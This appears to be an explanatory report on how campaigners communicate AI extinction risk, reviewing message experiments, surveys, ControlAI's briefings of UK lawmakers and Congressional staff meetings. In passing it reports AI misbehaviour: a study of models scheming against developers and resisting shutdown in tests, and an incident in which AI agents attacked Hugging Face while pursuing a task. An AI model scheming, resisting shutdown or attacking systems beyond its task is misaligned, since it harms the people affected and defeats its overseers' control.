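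Videos raised estimates by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did, but the format may not be the reason, because the videos also had different speakers and arguments. A CNN clip did especially well. One reader of the study credited Stephen Hawking's reputation, and another credited the smooth delivery of the writer James Barrat. Some items probably worked better than others, because the actual spread was 38 percentage points, and chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 20 with ten groups of 50.

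Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports that the group tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023. This time participants also rated their concern from 0 to 10.

| News item | Average rise in estimated chance of extinction | Average rise in concern |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 points | 1.3 |
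| *The Economist* | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | About 4 points | 0.9 |

The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. This explanation fits the results for concern but not those for probability estimates. One *Time* article moved estimates nearly three times as far as another *Time* article, and the Fox News video did about as well as *The Economist*. With only 50 people per item, much of this variation could be chance.

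A more recent experiment, Hou, Hao and colleagues' *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), included a more alarming text. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found little sign that it does. But one group read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. The 97 readers who passed a comprehension test came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The experiment was inconclusive on whether the packet changed their belief that humans might lose control of AI, which is central to the argument that AI could cause extinction.

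The drop in the Doomsday readers' opinion of AI's effect on society is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result on safety testing is less certain, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, and the later questions may have led people to give gloomier answers. The people who read neutral packets answered the same questions and could have served as a control group, but the researchers compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones.

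Noah Wilson's pilot study of 100 people relied on readers' own reports of how their views had changed, a weaker method because people may not remember exactly how concerned they were before. After a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks.

### Fear and hope

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful version emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

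| Outcome | Effect of the articles | What seemed to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | The fearful article raised it most, then the mixed, then the hopeful | Fear, partly offset because readers found the fearful article less credible |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three raised it, with no reliable difference between them | Fear, credibility and a belief that regulation would work |
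| Support for a six-month pause in AI development | The fearful article raised it most | Fear increased support and hope reduced it |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | The fearful and hopeful articles raised it slightly | Strong emotion of either kind |

In the control group, 2% of people gave the risk the highest rating, 7 out of 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. With about 300 people in each group, that is roughly 6 people compared with 27, a difference too large to be due to chance. The fearful article also cut the share giving the lowest rating to a third of the control group's.

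The most useful finding for a campaigner is about regulation. Average support for it was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though not by a reliable margin. Roniger attributes this partly to their stronger belief that regulation would be effective. A frightened person who thinks no law could help has little reason to support one, so a speaker who wants a law should explain how it would reduce the danger. Roniger notes that Republicans already saw higher risks but were less supportive of regulation, so frightening them further might achieve little.

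The explanations in the table's last column are less certain than the effects. Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not the emotions, so people who already distrusted AI may have felt more afraid while reading and also been readier to support a pause. She used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the articles may have mattered. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and asks readers to treat the results with caution.

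Stories about individual victims can also raise concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, which Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. Each participant read either a story about one victim of a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons, or statistics about the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the stories raised it more.

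Human extinction has no victims yet, so a speaker would have to tell the story of someone harmed in a smaller incident.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

The Harvard event in March 2026 gave its audience much more information than a short article would. The average estimate among the 89 people who answered both surveys rose by about six points, and Kestin and Soares found that people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more.

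| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining respondent had heard nothing at all.)

The groups gave similar estimates beforehand, so newcomers did not move further simply because they started lower. They may have moved further because the arguments were new to them, while others had already made up their minds. The experts' result comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found some objections more convincing, such as the point that a model trained on human writing may understand human values better.

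Respondents also became more confident in their answers, especially the newcomers, whose average confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely changed their beliefs, but a skilled speaker can also make an audience more confident of a false conclusion.

The study has three limitations besides the lack of a control group. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the study and the book the talk was based on, so he had an interest in finding that the talk worked. The researchers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who had found the arguments surprising may have understated what they knew. Another 40 people answered the first survey but had no matching answers to the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the results overstate the effect. Even if none of the 40 had changed their answer,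 29 of 129 people would have given a higher answer after the talk and only 6 a lower one.

The audience was also very unusual, because nearly everyone in it already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

### How Seismic ranked 18 messages

The Seismic Foundation works on public engagement with AI risk. In October 2025, it and two partner organizations surveyed 1,063 Americans to learn which messages would make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports the results of the survey, which used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling).

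1. The researchers wrote 18 short messages of similar length. There were three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.
2. A participant saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling.
3. The participant did this 15 times with different sets of four. That makes 60 places for 18 messages, so each message came up three or four times per person, and about 3,500 times in the whole survey.
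4. The researchers turned the choices into a score for each message. The simplest method is to subtract the number of "least" choices from the number of "most" choices and divide by the number of times the message appeared. A message that appeared 3,500 times and received 1,050 "most" choices and 700 "least" choices would score +0.1.
5. They averaged the scores of the three messages on each theme.

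MaxDiff has an advantage over asking people to rate messages from 1 to 5, because it makes them choose between messages even if they like them all and could give each one a 5.

Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

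The ranking doesn't show that extinction messages fail. Participants had to choose one "most" and one "least" from each set of four, so some message would come last even if they all worked. The invented figures below show two situations that would produce the same ranking.

| Message people read | Share who would contact a representative if every message works | Share if hardly any message works |
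|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction | 25% | 10% |
| Children | 28% | 11% |
| Jobs | 30% | 12% |

MaxDiff can't show how well the extinction message works compared with no message, because everyone in the survey saw messages. The message could more than double the number of people who act, if every message works, or achieve nothing, if hardly any does. Seismic also didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed or whether anyone later signed a petition. It asked participants to judge what would move them, which people often get wrong.

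Seismic's ranking doesn't show how extinction messages affect people who aren't already convinced, because Seismic didn't sort participants that way. Most of the belief studies found that these messages do shift newcomers' beliefs. Some readers have still taken the ranking as proof that the extinction framing fails. In a discussion of *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post about what AI campaigners could learn from climate campaigners, one person cited the ranking as evidence that this framing is the least likely to reach "anyone not already convinced".

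Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a theme. Without one very low-scoring message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, the average for mental health would have risen to about zero. Extinction may also be at a particular disadvantage in a single sentence, because few people can fill in the steps between a chatbot and everyone's death, while everyone already knows how a person loses a job.

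The ranking does support the narrower conclusion that a campaigner with one sentence to get a typical American to sign a petition about AI should probably not make it about extinction.

### Why extinction came last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons why people resist warnings of extinction. Its authors concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI, but other studies allow a rough test.

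The first is terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. If that were the main problem, frightening messages should fail to raise people's estimates of the risk. Roniger's fearful article raised them more than her hopeful one, and also made people slightly more willing to read about the subject. The theory doesn't fit Seismic's ranking well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked above messages about inequality, though they are much more likely to remind people of death. Messages about children ranked second, even though Seismic's focus groups repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had died by suicide when discussing children.

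The paper also attributes this to exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. This bias could make an AI takeover seem far away, but it should also weaken warnings about AI taking jobs, which ranked first. In the surveys covered earlier, the public gave higher chances of extinction than AI researchers did, and most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. People therefore don't seem to be dismissing the danger because they think AI is developing slowly.

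The remaining explanation, the self-reference effect, has better support. People engage more with information they can connect to their own lives. Engagious found a small example in its July 2026 focus groups. The claim that AI makes people dumber didn't move participants, because those who used AI didn't think it was doing that to them. Participants did worry about its effect on children's education. When Engagious replaced the claim with "AI is dehumanizing", the message did much better.

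People may rank jobs above extinction simply because they think job losses are more likely and will come sooner, which would explain the ranking without a fear of death. Even someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may put jobs first if they think their employer is already replacing people with AI. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than extinction. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason for rejecting the 2023 statement was that other problems mattered more.

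### What September 2026 showed

In November 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* claimed that three years of prominent extinction warnings had not produced "mass public mobilization". It cited Google data showing that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when the press reported a 16-year-old's suicide. The paper acknowledges that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political activity.

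Their account was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but they went further and wrote that campaigners "cannot effectively engage people on existential risk". That claim is hard to maintain after the warnings by Jacob Coxon and his colleagues in September 2026, which drew an enormous audience and quick responses from dozens of members of Congress. Those warnings contained no softer message about jobs or children, so the subject itself doesn't drive people away.

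The claim about mobilization has held up better, since voters still put other problems first in late October.

The events also raise doubts about the paper's theory that lawmakers won't act against powerful companies until the public makes AI a priority. Lawmakers proposed strong bills while AI was still a low priority for voters. But none of those bills had become law by early December, and public pressure may matter more when bills come to a vote.

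### Whether to talk about extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners and critics disagree about how much attention extinction should get. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The editors called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive and wanted discussion of "actual risks". Seismic takes extinction seriously but gives similar advice about public messages.

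Researchers have tested the objection that extinction stories distract from present harms more thoroughly than any other objection. In Hoes and Gilardi's second study, headlines about extinction lowered people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the probability of such a result arising by chance was 5.1%, just above the usual 5% limit. The same headlines seemed to make people think immediate harms slightly more likely, and the larger third study found no clear effect on either rating. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion of present and future risks "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

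Five headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, though. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that they don't show whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Even if individuals worry about both dangers, a government department with ten staff might work on only one.

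Seismic also has a strategic reason for emphasizing everyday harms. In its June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Seismic hopes that people with such worries will demand safety tests before release, independent audits, and rules that make companies liable for harm, which could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. It admits that the plan may fail, because politicians could respond to worries about chatbots and children with age limits and parental controls, which would do nothing about a system that escapes human control.

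The dispute therefore depends partly on which law a campaigner wants. Compulsory testing has many justifications, so a group that wants it can leave extinction out. A worldwide ban on superintelligence is much harder to justify by talking about jobs, so a group that wants one will eventually have to make the argument about extinction. A ban also starts with less support. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban, and they still supported oversight when pollsters worded the question differently.

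The most familiar worry about AI may not be the best one to use. In 2026 the research group Social Change Lab compared eleven harms from AI in a randomized experiment with about 3,500 people. Job loss was the harm people most often raised on their own, but one of the weakest at making them willing to act. This fits with Seismic's focus groups, where participants cared about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. Extinction resonated least in the Social Change Lab trial too, but reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. People may need to see how a catastrophe could happen before they worry about it. The trial also found that anger predicted willingness to act but anxiety didn't, so Roniger's frightened readers might not have acted.

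Engagious' work suggests that campaigners can combine the two kinds of message. Its script began with current problems, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to the Hugging Face attack, future catastrophes and, finally, specific policies. The August version also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by naming films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but many were horrified by the attack, which most had not heard of.

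Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that American rules wouldn't restrain China, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures too, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them well. Both concerns fit Roniger's finding that people need to believe a law will work.

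Engagious published no sample sizes or scores, and it never tested the script in a different order. The everyday harms may have prepared people to accept the catastrophic ones, as the firm believes, or the account of the attack might have worked just as well on its own. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to hear about the attack with or without the everyday harms and then asking them to contact a representative.

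### What each study measured

In most of these studies, participants answered immediately after the message, so the results provide little evidence of how long any effect lasts. The table covers the main studies.

| Study | Compared with | What the researchers measured | Result for extinction messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 | The same people before the message | Estimated chance of extinction from AI | Average rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
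| Roniger | A random group that read no article | Perceived risk, and support for regulation and a pause | Fear raised perceived risk most; all three articles raised support for regulation |
| Hoes and Gilardi | A random group that read no headlines | Ratings of catastrophic and immediate harms | AI seemed more capable of catastrophe; no consistent change for immediate harms |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Messages on five other themes | Which messages people found most and least compelling as reasons to act | Last of six themes |
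| Kestin and Soares | The same people before the event | Estimated chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Average rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Hou and colleagues | The same people before the reading | Views of AI's social effects, safety testing and loss of control | More negative on social effects and testing; inconclusive on loss of control |
| Engagious | An earlier script, heard by different people | Reactions during focus groups | More plausible with a real incident than with warnings from company heads |

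## Briefing lawmakers and their staff

Unlike participants in message experiments, lawmakers may have to vote on the issue and defend their vote to hostile questioners. One of the fullest public accounts of meetings with them comes from ControlAI, which has briefed UK politicians on extinction risk since late 2024 and asked them to sign a statement about it. More than 100 have signed, although insiders had predicted that nobody would. This shows that politicians are willing to sign such a statement, but it is much weaker evidence that briefings lead to laws.

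### Little time and many lobbyists

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems. Some members of the House of Lords have none. About 80–85% of the politicians in these early briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

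AI companies have many more people to put their case. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* cites a count of 299 US federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. That is more than one for every two members of Congress, though these companies also lobby on many issues other than AI. In Britain, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025. The industry had 8.7 meetings at the department in charge of technology for every one that anybody else had.

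Lawmakers also need an argument they can repeat, because an MP who signs a statement about extinction may have to explain it to a journalist. As García Martínez points out, "It was a compelling pitch from nice people" would not be an adequate explanation. ControlAI therefore relies on short lines such as "AI is grown, not built", meaning that engineers train an AI system on data instead of writing its behavior line by line.

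### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. Its briefings usually go like this:

1. Staff email lawmakers they have never met, and keep emailing those who don't reply. García Martínez first looked for politicians with an interest in AI, but that was slow. Nobody has been angry about the reminders, and some have been grateful for them.
2. Before the meeting, they read what the lawmaker has said in Parliament about AI.
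3. Two of them, as a rule, spend about 45 minutes with the lawmaker. They present the experts' warning, then explain how companies build AI and why nobody can fully control the result.
4. They ask questions to find out what lies behind any doubts. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Others think that an AI system must be conscious or evil to deceive people.
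5. They ask the lawmaker to support a written statement, and to suggest a colleague who might want a briefing.

García Martínez learned to mention the request earlier after a parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A lawmaker can sign a statement, question a minister or propose an amendment, even though one lawmaker can't stop superintelligence alone.

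The campaign statement first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then says that specialized AI brings benefits, while superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

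This is easier to sign than it may sound, because the sentence about extinction reports what other people have said. A lawmaker can agree with it without having a personal view of the odds. It also leaves out the 2023 statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which many people who rejected that statement disliked. The policy request is for the government to do something it had already promised. Even so, the first MPs and staff to see the text told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

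### A bare claim or a list of names

According to García Martínez, an adviser who opens the meeting with "AI poses an extinction risk" will probably hear "How so?" and must then defend the claim on personal authority, before the lawmaker knows anything about how AI works.

The other way is to attribute the warning to the signatories of the 2023 statement and show lawmakers the list of names. The adviser explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the heads of the big AI companies. As lawmakers read down the page, some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." García Martínez then admits to having been just as surprised, and asks what could be worrying the people who build the technology.

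The second opening gives the adviser a much easier claim to defend, because anyone can quickly check whether these people signed the statement, whereas people still disagree about whether AI could kill everyone. The lawmaker can also cite the list of signatories later, when someone asks why an MP is talking about human extinction. The adviser still has to answer "How so?", but the lawmaker is now interested in the answer.

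ControlAI never tested one opening against the other. In the AI Impacts poll, an appeal to expert opinion did worse than ten other arguments. That may have been chance, or it may have been because the poll's readers saw an anonymous "5%", while lawmakers see famous names and no number. Speakers who mention the Nobel Prizes of Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind should say that both won in 2024, a year after they signed the statement.

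Some parliamentarians object that the company heads are only hyping their product to attract investors. García Martínez calls this a fair concern but points to the independent scientists on the list and to employees who were willing to give up shares to speak out.

### Articles, polls, bridges and a short video

García Martínez brings recent news articles to meetings, and lawmakers often ask to keep them. Articles suggest that the public is interested, and they stay on the desk after the visitors leave. They can also mislead. The headline of one on the list, "'Scheming' ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down", makes a researchers' test sound like something that happened to an ordinary user.

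ControlAI also shows lawmakers polling it did with YouGov. In the UK, 79% of respondents supported an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before release. These figures can reassure lawmakers that these policies are popular, but people often support measures that wouldn't change how they vote.

Another argument is that if AI is as dangerous as other strictly regulated industries, its makers should have to meet strict standards too. Engineers must show that a bridge can hold several times its expected load, drug companies must run trials, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. García Martínez warns that the conversation can easily drift from AI to bridges.

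A bigger weakness in the comparison is that engineers can calculate what a bridge will carry, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for a superintelligent system. A rule that companies must prove safety first could therefore amount to a ban until someone invents such a calculation. ControlAI wants a ban, so it may accept that result, but a lawmaker who agrees to the principle should know that it could have this effect.

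ControlAI uses a video of under two minutes to show that loss of control is more than a theory. The video, from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, summarizes a 2024 study of models that schemed against their developers in tests. It is short enough for a busy politician, but the adviser should add that researchers had set up the situation. García Martínez often jokes that one robot doing a backflip gives people more of a gut sense of what is coming than any polished pitch. If that is true, it is a little worrying, because a backflip has nothing to do with whether anyone can control the robot.

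### 140 briefings and 125 signatures

| By | Briefings | Supporters | Share who signed after a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 70 parliamentarians | Not reported | About 1 in 3 |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings since September 2024, 14 of them with staff only | Over 100 | About 1 in 2 |
| May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 | 48.5% |

Of the 140 briefings, 42% were with the House of Commons, 35% with the House of Lords, and the rest with the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because they had to take the risk alone. The number of supporters then grew steadily to 40 or 50, and faster after that, as supporters introduced their colleagues and hesitant MPs saw people they trusted on the list.

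The 48.5% counts only lawmakers who signed after a briefing. If about 160 were briefed, that is roughly 78 of the 125 signatures. The other 47 or so came from lawmakers who signed without a briefing or before theirs began. Dividing 100 supporters by 126 briefed parliamentarians includes such signatures, so it could wrongly suggest that four in five agreed after a briefing.

Those 47 also illustrate the main problem with the figures, the lack of a comparison group. Some of the 78 might have signed after an email too. The share who signed rose from a third to a half, perhaps because the briefings improved, because colleagues had already signed, or because supporters introduced ControlAI to people likely to agree. García Martínez also notes that AI was becoming harder to ignore.

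The lawmakers also selected themselves. ControlAI wrote to all of them, and those who accepted a briefing were probably more curious or worried about AI than those who never replied. The 125 supporters are about 9% of all UK lawmakers, and briefing the other 91% would not necessarily lead half of them to sign.

Signing is also much easier than legislating. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, presented the signatures as proof that it works. A critic replied that only 35 of the 112 supporters at the time were MPs, out of 650 in the Commons. An ordinary motion about the dangers of chatbots had support from 33 MPs. The critic also searched for what five of the MPs who signed had said about AI, and found only one speech about superintelligence. The other four had said nothing about AI or had talked about deepfakes and data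 centers.

Some supporters have since done more than sign. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which had 11 co-sponsors from three parties, would let a minister order AI systems or data centers to be shut down in an emergency. Sobel then proposed banning superintelligence altogether. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban that September. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The lawmakers' request went much further than the original statement, which supports ControlAI's belief that lawmakers will go further once they understand the issue.

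### How fast other campaigns recruited

lgonza's post on the Effective Altruism Forum is the main outside assessment of the campaign, although "outside" is generous. It comes from members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The post openly admits the conflict of interest.

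The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns and concludes that it was among the fastest at gaining supporters, with only about three staff briefing politicians. However, the supporter totals it compares combine MPs with peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The table shows how many MPs four of the campaigns recruited per year, calculated from the assessment's figures.

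| Campaign | Request | MPs who agreed | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Support a statement on AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |
| The Big Ask | Sign a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | At least 118 |

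By this measure ControlAI recruited at the same rate as Zero Hour and more slowly than the other two. Its lead over Zero Hour comes from peers and devolved politicians, who have less say over UK law than MPs do.

ControlAI had a harder subject than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, and the People's Pledge could draw on decades of hostility to the European Union, but hardly any politicians had heard of superintelligence. Friends of the Earth's campaign, the Big Ask, is the most useful comparison because it ended in a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008. The Big Ask had more than 100 staff, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs.

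### Meetings in Congress

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held in May and June 2023 while at the Center for AI Safety. Akash got the meetings by sending a short email to staff who worked on technology policy. Most of those who replied were fairly junior. They had perhaps 100 priorities and no time to study AI, and were glad to meet someone who would explain what a language model is.

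Akash had expected people to laugh at the idea of extinction, but few did. Many seemed worried but had no plans to act and were pleased that someone else was working on it. About one office in ten was considering legislation. Akash found about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help advance a bill.

Many staffers asked to see a draft bill, which Akash didn't have. Akash would now bring one, along with a one-page summary, because the written proposal for these meetings ran to more than 20 pages. One reader of the dialogue added that committees and their chairs decide which bills advance, and that the least powerful offices are the easiest to meet. A campaigner may therefore hold many meetings without reaching the offices that decide.

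Akash usually listed loss of control as one of several dangers, and regretted not emphasizing it more. In a later comment on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash put more weight on explaining sudden leaps in AI's abilities and AI that automates AI research. Akash thought officials had become more open to hearing about both.

ControlAI brought its approach to Washington in mid-2025. It says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff, and has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. Most of those briefed were staff. According to lgonza, ControlAI's team of little more than one full-time person had met 18 members of Congress by May 2026.

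It is too early to say what these briefings achieved. *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on September 3, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links such bills in the US and UK to fears that powerful systems will escape human control. ControlAI had campaigned for a ban in both countries, but so had others, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer.

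### What changed for Ted Lieu

Lawmakers who publicly acknowledge extinction risk may still be reluctant to legislate on it. Representative Ted Lieu signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and said that year that AI had him "freaked out". But in 2024, when he co-chaired a House task force on AI, he told a reporter that being scared of advanced models was not enough to write a law, and that he needed to know what specific harm the law would prevent. Technology companies were lobbying hard against strict rules at the time, which may also have influenced him.

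In July 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu said he was "still freaked out" and that AI had advanced much faster than he had thought possible (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). Eight days later, he and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), calls the danger "no longer theoretical" and names two problems: the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic models with such strong hacking abilities that the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut them down.

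The attack gave Lieu the concrete threat he had asked for. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes it in words any voter could repeat, saying the model "was just trying to finish its homework". Lieu then points out that factories, subways and even jet skis have off switches, an argument much like ControlAI's about bridges and aircraft. His story is simpler than the facts, because most of the agents already had the answers he says they were looking for.

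Lieu's case suggests that a lawmaker can sincerely accept a warning about extinction and still not act until something specific happens. But he is only one lawmaker, and the earlier warning may have made him more ready to respond to the attack.

### Whether to start with extinction

Advocates disagree about whether to tell officials plainly that AI could kill everyone or to begin with narrower risks, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons. Nate Soares is among the strongest advocates of speaking plainly. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from the online companion to his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives four reasons to raise extinction directly. Listeners notice when someone is hiding their real concern. Officials are more willing to hear about extinction than advocates assume. Solving a narrower problem won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. And there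 may be no time to introduce the subject gradually.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner where he urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest said only that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares also says that five of the seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached about their book praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it in private would do so in public, which is a serious limitation for advocates who need votes.

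Soares and his critics draw opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file what were roughly annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill thought a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares thinks it should have been stronger and named extinction openly, because nobody who expected everyone to die would respond by asking for annual reports. He believes opponents therefore saw it as an attempt to burden a normal industry. One critic answered that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and would have won over nobody. Soares recalls telling the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would do more good in the public debate, so the two sides partly disagree about what the bill was for.

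Alfour thinks most lawmakers have never heard the argument, and that once they have, "Persuasion is literally the easiest step." A reader replied that attention may be enough to get a vague statement signed, but a law that would cost companies a lot of money requires conviction. Lieu's history fits the reader's view better, as does the senior Democrat's remark in September 2026 that extreme predictions usually undermine a speaker's credibility.

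The strongest evidence for starting with narrower risks concerns the public, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) relies on it. The post cites the Social Change Lab trial, in which extinction scored 14 out of 100 for making people willing to act and environmental harm scored 100. It also compares PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against one data center in Pennsylvania, which got more than 1,800 signatures. That comparison is unfair, since signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest. The post also acknowledges that talking about extinction worked on UK parliamentarians. A lawmaker in a 45-minute meeting has time to follow an argument that is too long to explain to a passerby in ten seconds.

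Advocates can speak plainly to lawmakers without claiming a high probability of extinction or demanding a ban. Soares objects to people who believe the danger is large but say only that even a tiny chance would matter. Someone who believes the chance is 5% can honestly say so. He also suggests telling a senator that the two sides can work together where their interests overlap, even if they disagree about extinction. ControlAI takes a similar approach. It refuses to support measures that don't address extinction, such as a moratorium on data centers, but it endorsed Lieu's bill as a step in the right direction.

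Nobody has directly compared the gradual approach with the plain one. Akash mostly used the first and ControlAI the second, and officials were polite and curious both times, but the meetings took place in different countries and years. ControlAI could compare them by choosing at random which briefings open with extinction. If a third of lawmakers signed after one approach and half after the other, it would take about 135 lawmakers in each group to detect the difference reliably. That is feasible, since Andrea (2026) reports that ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, and researchers in Brazil have run a randomized trial with far more mayors. ControlAI would also need to follow the lawmakers for a year or two to see which group did more beyond signing.

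## Assembling an accurate case: a worked example

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI risk is real and important. Critics complained that it would reward arguments for being convincing rather than true. Anyone preparing a case for a lawmaker has the same problem, because the most persuasive wording of a claim is often not the most accurate.

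### The arguments competition

*$20K in Prizes AI Safety Arguments Competition* asked for paragraphs, or one-liners of up to 25 words, aimed at policymakers, technology executives or AI researchers. The organizers promised to judge entries on "effectiveness and epistemic soundness" and to reject misleading ones.

One commenter called the project "epistemically absolutely awful" because it paid people to write persuasive one-liners and offered nothing for arguments that AI risk is no big deal. The commenter accepted that the contest might still be worth running, but suggested rewarding quick, memorable explanations instead. Moderators of the forum LessWrong then took the announcement off the front page, which they reserve for posts that try to explain rather than persuade.

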